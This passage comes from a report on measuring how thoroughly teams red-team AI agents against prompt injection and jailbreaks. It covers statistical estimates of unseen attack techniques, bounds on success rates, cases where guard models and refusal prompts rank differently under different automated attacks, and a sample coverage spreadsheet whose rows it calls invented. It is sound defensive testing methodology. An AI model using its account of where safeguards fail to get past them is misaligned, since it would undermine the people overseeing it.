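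The same counts give a rough idea of how many techniques are missing. *STADS* (2018), which applies methods from ecology to automated software testing, uses an estimate by the statistician Anne Chao. With f₂ for the number of techniques seen twice, the number still unseen is at least about

f₁² / (2f₂) = 81 / 8 ≈ 10.

The team has found 16 techniques and could probably find at least ten more with its search. The two estimates are compatible, since the missing techniques may each be rare.

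With only 60 attacks, the 15% is very uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n).

For n = 60 and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), this comes to 0.67, so the true chance could in principle be anywhere from zero to 82%. The team would need about 2,600 successes to guarantee an error below ten percentage points. The usual error is much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for any mixture of techniques, but a small team should still treat 15% as a rough estimate. It also shouldn't predict too far beyond its current sample. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), a standard formula for predicting the number of new types works well until the sample has doubled, but can become unstable after that.

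The estimate also assumes that the next attack is produced the same way as the first 60, with the same generator, target and settings. Most of the searches in this report violate that assumption. AutoRedClaw prioritises combinations it has rarely tried, and AutoPI goes through its list in a fixed order and stops at the first success. A team could instead set aside part of its budget for attacks that combine tactics at random, with no learning between attempts, and calculate the estimate from those. Even then, the 15% applies only to what the team's own generator will find next, and a real attacker may choose attacks quite differently.

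If the person or model labelling attacks has to choose from a fixed list of 34 techniques, a new technique will be labelled as the most similar one on the list, and the estimate will be too low. The list should include an "other" category, and each attack placed there should have a short description.

No published red-teaming study seems to have used these estimates to count attack techniques, although similar work is appearing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) estimates the chance of unseen failures with a method that stays valid even if testers check the result repeatedly and use it to decide when to stop. With the ordinary estimate, a team should fix the number of attacks in advance, or it may stop when the figure happens to be low. The paper also mentions another 2026 paper that applies Good-Turing directly to AI evaluation.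 *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that a machine-learning system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably.

### What a filled cell can hide

Any taxonomy leaves out attacks that its creators didn't know about or chose to exclude. For example, AutoPI doesn't use strings optimised token by token. It also tries one sub-technique at a time, whereas the typical human-written injection in the PIATLAS collection combines three techniques. The 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 groups of three, so no team will test every combination.

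A filled cell may also rest on a very narrow test. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, found that all the prompts for one attack family in a public dataset contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in the attached string. A detector could do well on that family just by recognising the request. To test the family properly, the study had to build a new version with 850 different requests.

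The choice of attack within a cell can reverse the ranking of two defences. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards with two automated attacks on the same 100 harmful behaviours. One attack evolved prompts through a genetic search, and the other used a language model to write them.

| Safeguard | ASR, genetic search | ASR, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
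| Prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

A team that tested only with the genetic search would have kept the guard model and dropped the prompt, but testing only with the language model attack would have led it to do the opposite. The guard model did worse against the language model attack, even though that attack tried a median of 24 candidates per behaviour, compared with 720 for the genetic search.

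Even a strong adaptive attack can miss weaknesses that a more restricted one finds. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind report in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was limited to one particular technique. The general attacker was free to use that technique but hadn't made full use of it.

Few attempts in a cell are also weak evidence. By the same 95% bound used for *MIXAT*'s 40 requests, if all ten attacks in a cell fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. If all 30 fail, it could be as high as 10%.

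### A coverage record for a small team

A spreadsheet with one row per cell is enough. It resembles the tally AutoRedClaw keeps for its generator, but includes failed attacks as well as successful ones. These rows are invented.

| Risk | Technique | Entry point | Different requests | Attempts | Successes | Attacker | In training data? | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | Claimed authority | Email | 30 | 90 | 1 | Adaptive | Yes | 4 |
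| Wrong payment | Another language | Web page | 30 | 30 | 7 | Static | No | 4 |
| Leaked account data | Fake system message | Saved file | 2 | 20 | 0 | Static | No | 3 |
| Runaway costs | Any | Email | – | 0 | – | – | No | – |
| Deleted records | Any | Any | – | Not applicable: the agent has no tool for deleting | – | – | – | – |

The column for different requests shows that the third row is weak, because its 20 failed attacks came from only two requests. A team could count a cell as tested only after 30 different requests and report cells with fewer separately. The technique listed should describe the text that the agent received, which may differ from the instructions given to the attack generator. Each row should also link to its attacks so that the team can run them again.

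The cells should be based on the service's own risks, tools and sources of outside text, then checked against a public taxonomy for omissions. For example, five risks, four techniques and two entry points make 40 cells. If half of them don't apply, testing 30 attacks in each of the remaining 20 takes 600 runs. At AgentDojo's 2024 price of about six cents a run, this would cost about $36 for static attacks, excluding the cost of checking the results.

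Once the model, its prompt or its filters change, every existing row describes an older version of the system. The team can first rerun the tests in cells where attacks used to work, then use the rest of the budget on cells where the fewest distinct requests have been tried.
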